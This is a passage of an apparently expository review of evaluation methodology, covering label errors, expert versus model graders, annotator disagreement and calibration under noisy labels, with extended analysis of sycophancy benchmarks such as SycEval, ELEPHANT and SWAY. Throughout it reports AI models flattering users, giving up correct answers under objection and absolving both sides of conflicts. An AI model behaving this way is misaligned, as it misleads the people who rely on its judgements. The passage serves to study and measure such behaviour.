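Expert graders avoid some of these problems, but Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) found in *FindTheFlaws* that experts can also be less reliable than models. The researchers assembled five datasets of long answers in which specialists had identified errors. The medical dataset has 319 questions, adapted from medical exams, that they chose to be hard for a version of GPT-4. According to the answer key, the model got 80% wrong.

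Two clinicians answered each question after reading the model's response but without seeing the key. They typically spent about half an hour per question and could look things up. On 97 of the 319 questions, neither chose the answer in the key, and the researchers excluded these from their evaluation. The questions may have been too hard for the clinicians, the key may have been wrong, or British and American medical practice may differ. Selecting mostly questions that a model had failed would also raise the share of wrong labels, as the ImageNet screens did.

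Partway through the project, the researchers told the clinicians that the model did badly on these questions. After that, the one clinician who answered all the questions agreed with the model less often (58%, down from 69%) and with the answer key more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' answers hardly changed. This is weak evidence, because the later questions may have differed from the earlier ones, but it fits the idea that graders' expectations of a model can affect their judgements.

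The researchers then asked other clinicians to judge GPT-4's answers to the remaining 222 questions, and gave several models the same task.

| Grader | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A single clinician | 92% | 56% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 52% | 62% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95% | 21% | 83% |
| o3-mini | 100% | 22% | 84% |

The clinicians accepted more than half of the wrong answers. The best models accepted about a fifth, and they date from early 2025 or before; current models are much stronger. But the comparison favors the models. Only one clinician judged each question, and several together would probably have done better. In the surgery dataset, where three clinicians judged each answer, their majority vote was 91% accurate, about the same as o3-mini. The original exam questions and answers may also have been in some models' training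 data.

Experts were clearly better than models in Lojban, where a single expert correctly classified 92% of sentences as sound or flawed, compared with 84% for the best model. The better grader therefore depends on the subject, and evaluators should measure the error rates of human and AI graders before choosing whose judgements to use as reference labels.

A grader can also reject a wrong answer for the wrong reason. On graduate-level science problems, GPT-4o recognised 75% of the flawed solutions but correctly described the first error in only 41%. A grader that can't locate an error may be relying on superficial signs that could fail on new kinds of mistakes. Another model judged whether two descriptions of an error matched, so these figures also contain some grader error.

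### Whether annotators disagree about one truth or hold different ones

When people disagree about a label, some may be wrong, or they may be applying different but reasonable standards. The measurement framework from Chew and colleagues separates an item's ambiguity, an annotator's lasting tendencies and momentary slips. In its basic form, it assumes that each item has one true label. They also propose a version in which each annotator can have their own:

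μᵢⱼ = μⱼ + δᵢⱼ

Here μⱼ is the shared interpretation of item j, and δᵢⱼ is annotator i's stable difference from it. For instance, two people may have different thresholds for calling "You're being ridiculous" offensive, and each may apply their own consistently. If δ is close to zero for everyone, it makes sense to speak of one right answer.

Repeated judgements can help distinguish these cases. Chew and colleagues used a dataset in which four annotators had labelled 500 pairs of sentences according to whether the second followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and had explained their choices. Two months later, each annotator reviewed all four annotators' labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. A label was probably a slip if the annotator who gave it later rejected it, but it may reflect a different interpretation if that annotator still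 accepted it and others rejected it.

Chew and colleagues then estimated what made a reviewer accept a label:

log-odds of acceptance = average + labeller + reviewer + item + pairing

The labeller term is higher for people whose labels reviewers generally accept more readily, and the reviewer term is higher for lenient reviewers. The item term is lower for sentences that everyone finds difficult. The pairing term shows whether a particular reviewer accepts a labeller's work more often than the other terms predict, perhaps because the two interpret sentences the same way. The variance of each term measures how much it contributes to disagreement.

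| Source of disagreement | Variance |
|---|---|
| Reviewer | 1.16 |
| Item | 0.94 |
| Pairing of labeller and reviewer | 0.23 |
| Labeller | 0.02 |

According to Chew and colleagues, if there is a single truth, the item variance should be much larger than the other three variances. If people have their own truths, the labeller and pairing variances should be much larger than the item variance. They conclude that people having their own truths fits this dataset better, but the table doesn't support that very well, because the labeller and pairing variances are both much smaller than the item variance. The large reviewer variance could mean that some reviewers are stricter than others.

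Another result from Chew and colleagues supports the conclusion better. On ambiguous items, the odds that a label differed from the consensus were about nine times higher, yet annotators were less likely to reject their own earlier labels. They seem to have disagreed with one another while standing by their own interpretations. But the study identified ambiguous items partly from the annotators' disagreements, which accounts for some of the ninefold increase, and four annotators are too few to measure differences between people precisely. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that annotators may also agree because they share a bad shortcut or had the same instructions.

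The same approach could improve the HH-RLHF audit. If the original annotators saw the disputed replies again and reversed their choices, their first labels were probably slips. If they made the same choices again, their disagreement with the arbitrators might reflect a real difference in taste, and an evaluator could report how many people prefer each reply instead of naming one as correct. But all these comparisons depend on people disagreeing with one another or with their own earlier choices, so they can't reveal a mistake that every annotator makes and repeats.

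### When training and test labels share a bias

A shared mistake is even harder to find if a model has learned it. Developers often divide one collection of human judgements into a training set and a test set, so any consistent bias in the judgements will be in both. A model can then score well because it has the same bias as the labels used to grade it.

Suppose a dataset consists of cars and trucks, and a quarter of the images show pickup trucks, which the annotators always label as cars.

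| Model | True accuracy | Score against the labels |
|---|---|---|
| Has learned to call pickups cars | 75% | 100% |
| Recognises pickups as trucks | 100% | 75% |

The worse model scores higher on this test. If the annotators had instead mislabelled a random quarter of the images, no model would have scored much above 75%, and that limit might have led someone to check the labels.

Cook and Klawa (2025) produced this effect in *The Achilles' Heel of AI* by adding systematic errors to the labels of an image dataset. Models still appeared accurate with a quarter of the labels wrong when the training and validation labels contained the same errors. The paper gives few details about the images, the models or the errors, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be in practice. The ImageNet networks that reproduced wrong labels from their training data are better evidence that the effect occurs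 outside such experiments.

Preference data can have the same problem. If raters consistently prefer fluent replies with invented citations, a model trained on their choices will learn to prefer them too, and will be scored as correct on a test made from the same raters' choices. The search that Song and colleagues used would probably miss this, because it looks for labels that conflict with similar ones, and a bias that all the raters share creates no conflict. The errors they confirmed in the HH-RLHF training data did conflict with other labels. Even after training on those errors, the model's preferences matched only 41% of them, compared with 71% of clean labels, because it had learned the opposite preference from the rest of the data. If the raters had shared a bias, the rest of the data would have taught the model that bias too.

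Evaluators can detect a shared bias by writing new test items on which the bias and the truth lead to different answers. TruthfulQA's critics did this with 131 questions whose false answers have the negations, hedges and extra length typical of its true ones. A classifier built from the small model Llama-3.2-3B and trained on TruthfulQA was right only 27% of the time on these questions, far worse than guessing. After training on the shorter version with fewer giveaways, it was right 45% of the time. The classifier had relied on wording, which would have raised its score on an ordinary test with the same giveaways. But evaluators can write such questions only for a bias they already suspect. To find other biases, they need labels from people who work differently from the original annotators, for example by checking each factual claim before seeing how a reply presents it.

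## Controlled tests of sycophancy

Sycophancy is easier to isolate than most biases because an evaluator can control what the user says. In a *paired comparison*, the evaluator asks the same model the same questions twice, changing one feature of the prompt the second time, and compares the answers. Any wrong labels or ambiguous questions are present both times, so they can't by themselves explain why the answers changed.

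### What needs a reference label

Suppose a model answers 1,000 multiple-choice questions, and the evaluator picks one option on each for the user to endorse. The model chooses that option on 120 questions when the user gives no opinion and on 400 when the user endorses it. The *follow rate*, the share of answers that match what the user asserted, is 40%, and the user's endorsement raised the share of questions on which the model chose that option by 28 percentage points. The evaluator can calculate both figures without knowing which options are correct.

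An evaluator needs an answer key to judge whether a model did harm by changing its answer after a user objected. Suppose 1,000 of a model's answers match the key, and the model abandons 100 of them after the user objects. The evaluator records a 10% rate of harmful changes. But if 50 of the 1,000 answers matched a wrong key and the model corrected 40 of those, only 60 of the changes replaced a right answer with a wrong one. The true rate is 60 out of the 950 answers that were initially right, or 6.3%. Only 5% of the labels for these 1,000 answers were wrong, but they accounted for 40% of the recorded harm because the model corrected most of its mistakes and kept most of its right answers.

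An error in the answer key can also hide harm, because a model that abandons a correct answer for the wrong one in the key appears to have accepted a valid correction.

### Timing and naming in SycEval

Even with a perfect answer key, a paired comparison can mislead if the two prompts differ in more than one way. SycEval, a 2025 benchmark by Aaron Fanous and colleagues, measures how often models change their answers when a user objects. The objections have four strengths: a bare objection, a claim of expertise, an invented justification and an invented citation, each added to the one before. The user objects either after the model has answered or in advance, in the same message as the question. On mathematics questions, the sycophancy rate was 61.75% for objections in advance and 56.52% for later ones, a difference that Fanous and colleagues attributed to timing. They found no significant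 difference on medical questions.

In *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (September 2026), Gupta, Jindal and colleagues pointed out another difference between the prompts. At the two weaker strengths, a user who objected after the model answered only told it that it was wrong, while a user who objected in advance also named an alternative answer, since there was no answer yet to object to.

Gupta and colleagues added the missing case, in which the user objects after the answer and names an alternative. Comparing this with the original late objection shows the effect of naming an answer. Comparing it with the early objection, which also names an alternative, is meant to show the effect of timing. The table gives changes in the follow rate, in percentage points. The two effects add up to the difference in SycEval's original comparison, apart from rounding.

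| Model and question format | Original comparison | Naming an answer | Objecting early |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +31.4 | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +15.8 | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +34.4 | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free-form | +12.4 | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free-form | +20.8 | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

Naming an answer raised the rate at which models followed the user by 14.1 to 48.9 points, and by 49.5 points for the weakest objections in Llama's free-form test. With naming held fixed, the timing effect reversed in three of the five conditions, where models followed the user less when the objection came first.

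In Llama's free-form test, adding a sentence that named an answer raised the follow rate by 49.5 and 47.5 points at the two of the four objection strengths where the original late objection didn't name one. At the other two, where it already did, the added sentence made a difference of only about 5 points, which was not statistically significant. Comparisons between strengths are confounded in the same way. Llama's follow rate rose by 16.8 points between the claim of expertise and the invented justification, but the late objection also starts naming an answer at that step, so the argument itself may explain little of the rise.

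The evidence about naming is stronger than that about timing, because adding a name changed only one sentence, whereas the early and late objections differed in wording as well as timing. In the multiple-choice test, the early objection asks why a certain answer is right, while the late one gives the user's own opinion and tells the model it is wrong. Bhalla and Gligorić cite experiments by Magda Dubois and colleagues, who found more sycophancy in response to statements than to questions, and still more when the user spoke in the first person. Wording might therefore explain part of the reversal. An experiment with more closely matched wording would test this.

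Gupta and colleagues also don't claim to know how much of SycEval's published gap comes from naming, because that gap combines all four strengths and the prompts are mismatched at only two. SycEval also tested commercial models, while the audit covered three small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) that are much weaker than today's leading ones. The fault in the prompts affects every model tested with them, but the size of the effect may vary greatly between models.

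### Harmful and helpful changes

A higher follow rate doesn't necessarily mean more harm. In the multiple-choice tests, the user named a wrong answer when the model had been right and the right answer when the model had been wrong. The audit reports the two groups separately:

| Change in the model's answer | Late objection, no answer named | Late objection, answer named | Early objection, answer named |
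|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B: right to wrong | 29.3% | 59.2% | 22.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B: wrong to right | 44.2% | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Qwen2.5-3B: right to wrong | 18.5% | 43.5% | 24.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B: wrong to right | 12.1% | 77.8% | 83.1% |
| Qwen3-4B: right to wrong | 2.0% | 1.0% | 6.9% |
| Qwen3-4B: wrong to right | 13.8% | 42.4% | 79.9% |

Naming an answer in a late objection raised Qwen3-4B's follow rate by 14.1 points without increasing harmful changes. The model accepted more of the user's correct suggestions and almost none of the wrong ones. Llama accepted 96% of the correct suggestions but also 59% of the wrong ones.

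Whether changing answers after an objection helps or hurts overall depends on how often the model was right initially. Llama's test had equal numbers of questions it had first answered correctly and incorrectly. After a late objection that named an answer, its accuracy rose from 50% to about 68%. If it had started at 90% and changed its answers at the same rates, its accuracy would have fallen to about 46%. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reporting harmful and helpful changes separately, because the choice of questions alone can raise or lower a combined rate.

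### Where the format instruction goes

Automatic grading usually requires an instruction such as "reply with a single letter". SycEval puts its instruction in the user's objection, but it could also go in the original question. Gupta and colleagues tried both on 36 multiple-choice questions that Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen3-4B had each answered correctly. Moving the instruction into the question raised the share of correct answers that Qwen2.5-3B gave up by 19.0 points and lowered Qwen3-4B's share by 7.8 points, widening the gap between the models by 26.8 points.

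This result is less secure than the one about naming. The two instructions were worded slightly differently, and the result is no longer statistically significant when corrected for all 41 comparisons in the paper. The free-form test was cleaner because it moved a sentence without rewording it, but the effect was smaller. Llama's follow rate fell by 5.1 points, while Qwen3-4B's barely changed. Most of Llama's improvement was in the harmful direction, with the share of right answers it gave up falling from 54.7% to 42.8%.

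Correcting the answer key would not fix either fault in SycEval, because both versions of each prompt used the same labels. The free-form tests also used a language model as the grader. Its grades matched the majority of four human annotators on 83% of 35 replies, and nearly all the mismatches were answers that the grader rejected and the majority accepted. Paired comparisons are still fairly reliable with such a grader, because its errors shrink the measured difference between the two prompts but don't reverse it, provided the error rates are the same for both.

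A controlled test can mislead if the grader's error rates change with the prompt. In one free-form test, the length limit cut off 21% of Qwen3-4B's replies when the instruction was in one place and 38% when it was in the other, and the grader counted cut-off replies as not giving in. Gupta and colleagues checked whether this could explain the difference between Qwen3-4B and Llama and found that it had almost no effect.

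### Reddit verdicts as reference labels

People also ask models for personal advice, where there is often no factual answer for the model to abandon. *ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measures *social sycophancy*, defined as excessive protection of the user's self-image. Much of the benchmark comes from the Reddit forum r/AmITheAsshole, where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. One part uses 2,000 posts in which the forum blamed the poster, and tests whether models reassure the poster anyway.

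The benchmark's first version, *Social Sycophancy* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025), used the verdict in each post's top comment as a "proxy for ground truth". *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) and *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) also take the label from the top-rated reply.

The forum calculates its official verdict differently. According to *Influence of the majority group on individual judgments in online spontaneous conversations* (2025), it waits 18 hours and then adds up the upvotes of all the comments supporting each verdict. Suppose the top comment blames the poster and has 900 upvotes, while two others absolve the poster and have 600 each. The official verdict is then not guilty, by 1,200 to 900.

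There is a reasonable case for using these verdicts. Many people take part. Each conflict used in *Controversy and Group Certainty Jointly Shape Everyday Moral Judgments* (2026) had at least 50 judgments, and most had over 100. Posters also tell the story from their own side, so when strangers still blame them, the strangers probably have good reason. A model that tells nearly everyone they were right also gives users no useful information, no matter which posters deserved blame.

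The objection to using these verdicts as labels is that they record the opinions of one group. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that the verdicts reflect the norms of Reddit users and, more broadly, of Western countries. In the first version of their paper, they noted that earlier work had found the forum too ready to absolve posters, while other critics thought it too harsh. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026), based on 126,716 comments whose writers' age and gender were known, reports that bias between groups predicts the verdicts. Voters can also see earlier comments, so their votes aren't fully independent. *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) goes further and treats such posts as typically having no single correct judgment.

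In the first version, Cheng and colleagues gave models 2,000 posts where the top comment blamed the poster and 2,000 where it absolved the poster, and asked for a one-word verdict. GPT-4o absolved 52% of the blamed posters and blamed 5% of the absolved ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash absolved 18% and blamed 47%. Overall, GPT-4o blamed about 27% of the posters and Gemini about 65%. That difference can be measured without labels, but judging whether GPT-4o was too lenient or Gemini too harsh requires them. Random label errors would raise both kinds of disagreement, so they can't easily explain GPT-4o's 52% and 5%, but labels that are consistently too harsh could.

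The comparison with people has another weakness. Cheng and colleagues subtract the rate at which human replies protect the poster's self-image from the rate at which a model's replies do. On the 2,000 forum posts, the difference averaged 46 points. But the human replies were top-voted comments on posts chosen because the forum had blamed the poster, so they are likely to be harsher than what an average person would write. This selection can't explain the 47-point difference on general advice questions, which Cheng and colleagues did not choose by verdict.

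Researchers also disagree about whether warmth should count against a model. Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues (2026), in *FIGS*, argue that benchmarks such as ELEPHANT penalise models for acknowledging a user's feelings and so encourage cold replies. They score factual firmness and emotional support separately. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* instead compares tone only on posts where both the model and the top comment say the user was wrong, so a warm reply can't be an indirect way of saying the user did nothing wrong.

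### Telling the same conflict from both sides

A model that disagrees with Reddit may simply have different moral standards. To rule this out, Cheng and colleagues took 1,591 posts whose authors the forum had absolved and had GPT-4o retell each story from the other party's side. They then asked models for a verdict on each narrator. A model with unusual but consistent standards should blame one narrator and absolve the other, even if it disagrees with Reddit about which. The score is the share of pairs in which the model absolves both:

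score = (number of pairs with "not the asshole" for both narrators) / (number of pairs)

On average, eleven models absolved both narrators in 48% of pairs. The rate was 15% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash, 22% for GPT-5, 40% for GPT-4o and 68% for Llama-3-8B. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (2026) calls absolving both narrators the clearest sign of excessive accommodation, on the grounds that it requires inconsistent moral judgments.

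ELEPHANT counts a model as sycophantic if it absolves both narrators of a conflict, which assumes that one of them is at fault. Sometimes neither is, and Reddit has a verdict for those conflicts, "No Assholes Here". ELEPHANT gives models only two choices, so a model can blame nobody only by absolving both narrators. Cheng and colleagues reduce this problem by choosing posts on which the forum took a clear side. But researchers often merge "No Assholes Here" with "Not the Asshole", as in the studies of intergroup bias and group certainty. If the labels behind ELEPHANT's pairs were merged in the same way, some of the pairs would have nobody at fault.

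The two stories may also contain different facts, which is a fault in the test items rather than in the verdicts. In one post, a 15-year-old is angry that their mother went out for drinks without making dinner. If the mother's version leaves out the child's age or the missing dinner, a careful reader could absolve her without being inconsistent. Wang (2026) checked for such losses in a five-week course project, *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, and found that 52% of the retold posts had lost important details. Using only the faithful retellings reduced the measured sycophancy rate by 13 points, though it remained substantial.

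A model might also absolve both narrators because it is lenient towards everybody, not just the user. Some evidence about this comes from a remedy that Cheng and colleagues tried, which was to rewrite the posts in the third person. This hardly changed how often models absolved both parties (from 40% to 35% for GPT-4o and from 67% to 68% for Llama-3.3-70B). Yet the share of pairs in which GPT-4o emotionally validated both parties fell from 69% to 29%. Its comforting language seems to depend much more than its verdicts on the user being one of the parties.

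The third-person stories still told only one side, and a model may respond as if the user is the person described. So the result doesn't show that the verdicts are free of sycophancy. A better test would give a model one neutral account with both parties' facts and change only which party the user claims to be.

Counting only double acquittals also favors harsh models, since a model that blames every user would score zero, the best possible result. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues therefore report how often a model blames both narrators as well. They trained the small model Qwen3-8B to prefer replies acceptable to everyone in a conflict, which reduced double acquittals from 62.9% to 26.6%. But the trained model blamed both narrators about as often as it absolved both, so it still gave them the same verdict in roughly half of the pairs.

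### A measure without labels

The SWAY score developed by Bhalla and Gligorić avoids both Reddit's verdicts and retold stories. They add a sentence to a fixed prompt that leans towards one verdict, such as "I'm certain OP is the asshole" (OP is the author of the post), and then replace it with its opposite. The score compares how often the model gives the first verdict in each case:

S = log₁₀[(P₊ + τ) / (P₋ + τ)]

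P₊ is the share of prompts on which the model gives that verdict when the sentence supports it, and P₋ is the share when the sentence opposes it. The constant τ, set to one millionth, prevents division by zero. If a model blames 70% of posters when the user is certain they are guilty and 35% when the user is certain they are innocent, S is log₁₀ 2, or about 0.30. A model scores zero if the sentence doesn't affect its verdicts.

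On Reddit posts, the six models' average scores ranged from 0.13 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 0.52 for Mistral Large 3, which correspond to giving the favoured verdict about 1.3 and 3.3 times as often. Scores generally increased with the user's stated certainty, and commands such as "Consider that OP is certainly an asshole" had the most consistent effect. Explicitly telling models not to be sycophantic was unreliable and made Llama 4 Scout more sycophantic. Having models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite worked better.

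Mistral scored 5.97 when choosing the better of two answers. With τ at one millionth, a model gets that score if it chooses the favoured answer 93% of the time when the user supports it and never when the user opposes it. The same behaviour would score about 1.97 with τ at 0.01, so the 5.97 does not show that the user's sentence made a choice nearly a million times as likely.

The score also depends on which verdict the evaluator counts. If a model says "guilty" on 90% of posts when the user leans that way and on 80% when the user leans the other way, S is 0.05. If the evaluator counts "innocent" verdicts instead, the shares are 20% when the user leans toward "innocent" and 10% when the user leans toward "guilty", and S is 0.30. The plain difference is 10 points in both cases, so it is useful to report alongside S.

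A low score doesn't mean the model's answers are good, since a model that always gives the same answer scores zero. Bhalla and Gligorić checked that their remedy hadn't made models do this. Models still gave a mixture of answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to evidence in the prompt for or against a claim.

### Questions whose answers the researcher builds in

Researchers can measure harmful agreement without worrying about bad labels by writing questions whose answers they can't get wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) uses simple arithmetic and facts such as which country a city is in. A user might claim that 18 − 12 is 5 and ask the model what it thinks. The researchers made the user's claim true in half the cases and false in the rest, and kept only questions that the model answered correctly when the user expressed no view.

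| | User's claim is true | User's claim is false |
|---|---|---|
| **Model agrees** | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| **Model disagrees** | Wrong disagreement | Correct disagreement |

Removing questions the model didn't know keeps ignorance from being mistaken for sycophancy, but the easy questions that remain produce little sycophancy to measure. Qwen3-30B, the main model in the study, agreed with false claims almost 0% of the time. A model that never agrees with a false claim about 18 − 12 may still agree with one about a difficult diagnosis, where it is less sure and the label is harder to check.

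The researchers used these questions mainly to study models' internal activity. For each type of agreement, they averaged this activity over examples that showed it and subtracted the average over examples that didn't, to get a direction for that type. The directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were nearly identical in the early layers and almost unrelated by layer 25. Adding the sycophantic direction to the model's activity made it agree with more false claims while leaving genuine agreement almost unchanged. The two kinds of agreement seem to differ inside the model even when the replies look the same.

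This might eventually help evaluators recognise sycophancy where they have no trustworthy answer key. But genuine and sycophantic agreement also differ in whether the claim is true, so the directions may partly reflect whether the model represents the claim as false. Vennemeyer and colleagues say the connection with honesty remains an open question. The method would also inherit the model's mistakes, because if the model represents a false claim as true, its agreement may look genuine.

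### When changing an answer is reasonable

An objection from a user can be evidence even if it comes without an argument. Suppose users object to 20% of a model's right answers and 60% of its wrong ones. If the model was 90% sure of its answer, an objection should reduce its confidence to

(0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.6) = 75%

and it should keep the answer. If it was only 60% sure, the same calculation gives 33%, and it should consider another answer. So whether giving in is sycophantic depends on how sure the model was and how reliable its users are, neither of which appears in a follow rate.

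In a scripted test such as SycEval, the user objects to every answer, so the objection gives no information about whether the model was right. The model has no way to detect this, and it may be applying a policy that works with real users and fails only because the test's user always objects. The invented citations make results hard to interpret in a similar way, because a model that changes its answer may be treating a fabricated source as reliable rather than favoring agreement with the user. Yang and colleagues cite Katherine Atwell and colleagues, who compared models with a Bayesian standard and concluded that rational updating doesn't fully explain sycophancy.

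A test can separate the effects of pressure and evidence by varying them independently. Pulipaka and colleagues criticise SycEval for labelling any change of answer as sycophancy, even if the change was justified. Their own test has two rules: a model should keep a supported view when the user merely insists, and change it when the user supplies good evidence. For example, suppose a team leader claims that a colleague missed a deadline on purpose. If the leader only asks the model to take their side, it should keep saying that nobody has shown intent. If the leader produces a verified message in which the colleague admits it, the model should change its view, and refusing to do so also counts as a failure.

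This definition is better than counting any change of answer as sycophancy, but it depends on a judgment about what counts as good evidence, which here is made by a language model. The benchmark also selects mildly for failures. Its makers built two versions of every scenario and, where possible, kept one that an existing model had failed. As with ImageNet, this selection will tend to keep cases in which the grader was wrong and the model's reply was fine.

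### Where sycophancy enters training

The usual explanation for sycophancy is that models learn it from human preferences. This explanation comes from *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, 2023), which reported that people often prefer a well-written answer that agrees with them to a correct one. Preference models, which developers train to predict people's choices, showed the same tendency. Preference datasets contain some signs of it too, in addition to the label errors that auditors have found. In the HH-RLHF dataset, Cheng and colleagues found that 47% of preferred replies avoided giving direct guidance, compared with 41% of rejected ones. Rates of emotional validation differed by only about one percentage point, and both kinds of reply were equally likely to accept the user's framing.

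Models don't necessarily learn sycophancy from data that reward it. In November 2026, Yang and colleagues tested whether they do, using three small models whose developers had released versions from each stage of training. In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict ordinary text. In *supervised fine-tuning*, it learns to imitate example replies. *Preference alignment* then trains it to favour the reply marked as better in each pair. Two of the models, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, also had a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The table gives three sycophancy scores as percentages: the rate of harmful changes in SycEval, agreement with the user's opinions, and an average of several ELEPHANT measures.

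| Test and model | Pre-trained | Fine-tuned | Preference-aligned | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval: SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval: OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval: Tülu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Opinions: SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| Opinions: OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Opinions: Tülu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT: SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
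| ELEPHANT: OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT: Tülu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

Preference alignment raised the score in only four of the nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. The fine-tuned models already scored at least 92% as high as the preference-aligned models. Yang and colleagues conclude that preference alignment is probably not the main cause of sycophancy.

The evidence about the earlier stages is less clear. Fine-tuning raised social sycophancy and agreement with opinions, but all three models made fewer harmful changes in SycEval after fine-tuning than after pre-training alone. SmolLM3 also went through a stage between pre-training and fine-tuning. Its SycEval score was only 24.5% after that stage, and fine-tuning more than doubled it. Pre-trained models often write incoherent replies, so some of their high SycEval scores may come from instability rather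 than deference. In the ELEPHANT tests, Yang and colleagues had to give the pre-trained models a different prompt format. Since small changes to a prompt can affect models differently, the comparison between the fine-tuned and preference-aligned versions is more trustworthy than the one between the pre-trained and fine-tuned versions.

Even that comparison doesn't measure the effect of preference alignment by itself, because a model that already agrees with users' opinions 92% of the time can't agree much more often. Tülu 3 had more room to rise, and preference alignment added 7.2 points on the opinion test. The largest increase after fine-tuning was 11.7 points on the same test, when OLMo 3 went through reinforcement learning on checkable tasks.

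Yang and colleagues also examined the training data. They found a direction in each model's internal activity associated with agreeing with the user, then measured how strongly each dataset activated it. On average, fine-tuning and preference data activated it similarly in SmolLM3, preference data activated it more in OLMo 3, and fine-tuning data activated it more in Tülu 3. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many fine-tuning examples as preference examples, and for each model the four datasets that activated the direction most were all fine-tuning data. This fits the test results but is weaker evidence than they are, because an example that activates the direction doesn't necessarily teach the model to agree. Preference alignment also trains a model on the difference between two replies, and in all three models the preferred replies activated the direction more than the rejected ones.

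Human preferences may also have influenced the fine-tuning stage indirectly. Leading commercial models, already trained on human preferences, wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so a small model could learn agreeable habits from their replies before its own preference alignment began. As a preliminary check, Yang and colleagues scored a dataset of human preferences from Stanford and found that it activated the direction less than either kind of training data. A more direct test would be to fine-tune one copy of the same model on replies written by people and another on replies written by preference-trained models.

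## Calibration measured against imperfect labels

Evaluators can detect some forms of sycophancy without an answer key, but they need labels to measure calibration, so any fault in the labels or the grader affects the result.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is *expected calibration error*, or ECE. The evaluator sorts the answers into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

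ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b and N is the total number. The table gives an example with 1,000 answers.

| Confidence | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–70% | 200 | 60% | 55% | 5 | 1.0 |
| 70–90% | 300 | 80% | 70% | 10 | 3.0 |
| 90–100% | 500 | 95% | 91% | 4 | 2.0 |

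The ECE is 6 percentage points.

Even with perfect labels, ECE can mislead. Hanada and Futami (2026), in *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels*, describe a predictor that gives half of all events a 25% chance and the other half a 75% chance, when events in both halves happen 50% of the time. Every prediction is off by 25 points, but if all the predictions go into one bin, the errors cancel and the ECE is zero. A low ECE also doesn't mean a model is accurate. A model that is always wrong and always states 0% confidence has no calibration error (*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, 2025).

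*Why Language Models Hallucinate* also reports that most models at the time had calibration errors above 70% on Humanity's Last Exam. Bad labels can explain only part of a gap that large. Suppose a quarter of the exam's labels were wrong and a model had answered all of those questions correctly. Fixing the labels would raise its accuracy by 25 points, which would reduce a 70-point gap between confidence and accuracy to 45 points.

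### What random label errors do

Suppose a model estimates the probability that each of many statements is true, and its estimates are perfectly calibrated. Among statements to which it gives probability p, a share p really are true. Now flip a random share e of the labels. A statement's label will be "true" if the statement is true and its label wasn't flipped, or if it is false and its label was flipped. The share labelled "true" is therefore

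p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = (1 − 2e)p + e

With p = 0.95 and e = 0.10, 86% of the statements will be labeled "true", so a perfectly calibrated model looks nine points overconfident. The distortion is zero at p = 0.5 and reverses below it. For example, 26% of the statements to which the model gives a 20% chance will be labeled "true", so the model seems to underestimate their probability.

If the evaluator records only the model's confidence in whichever of two answers it rates more likely, that confidence is never below 50%, and random label flips make a calibrated model look overconfident. Flips can also hide underconfidence. If 10% of the labels are flipped, a model that is right 95% of the time when its confidence is 86% will appear calibrated.

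### Strict and lenient graders

Graders often reject correct answers and accept wrong ones at different rates. If a grader rejects one correct answer in ten and accepts no wrong ones, measured accuracy is 0.9p, where p is the true accuracy, so a calibrated model looks overconfident at every confidence level. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the example of a judge that rejects 10% of correct answers and accepts 30% of wrong ones. This judge understates true accuracy above 75% and overstates it below. The table shows how a perfectly calibrated model would score under each kind of error.

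| Stated confidence and true accuracy | 10% of labels flipped | Rejects 10% of correct answers | Also accepts 30% of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 86% | 85.5% | 87% |
| 75% | 70% | 67.5% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| 20% | 26% | 18% | 42% |

A lenient grader can hide overconfidence. Suppose a model assigns 90% confidence to each answer and is right 80% of the time. If the grader accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, it will mark 90% of the answers correct, and the measured ECE will be zero.

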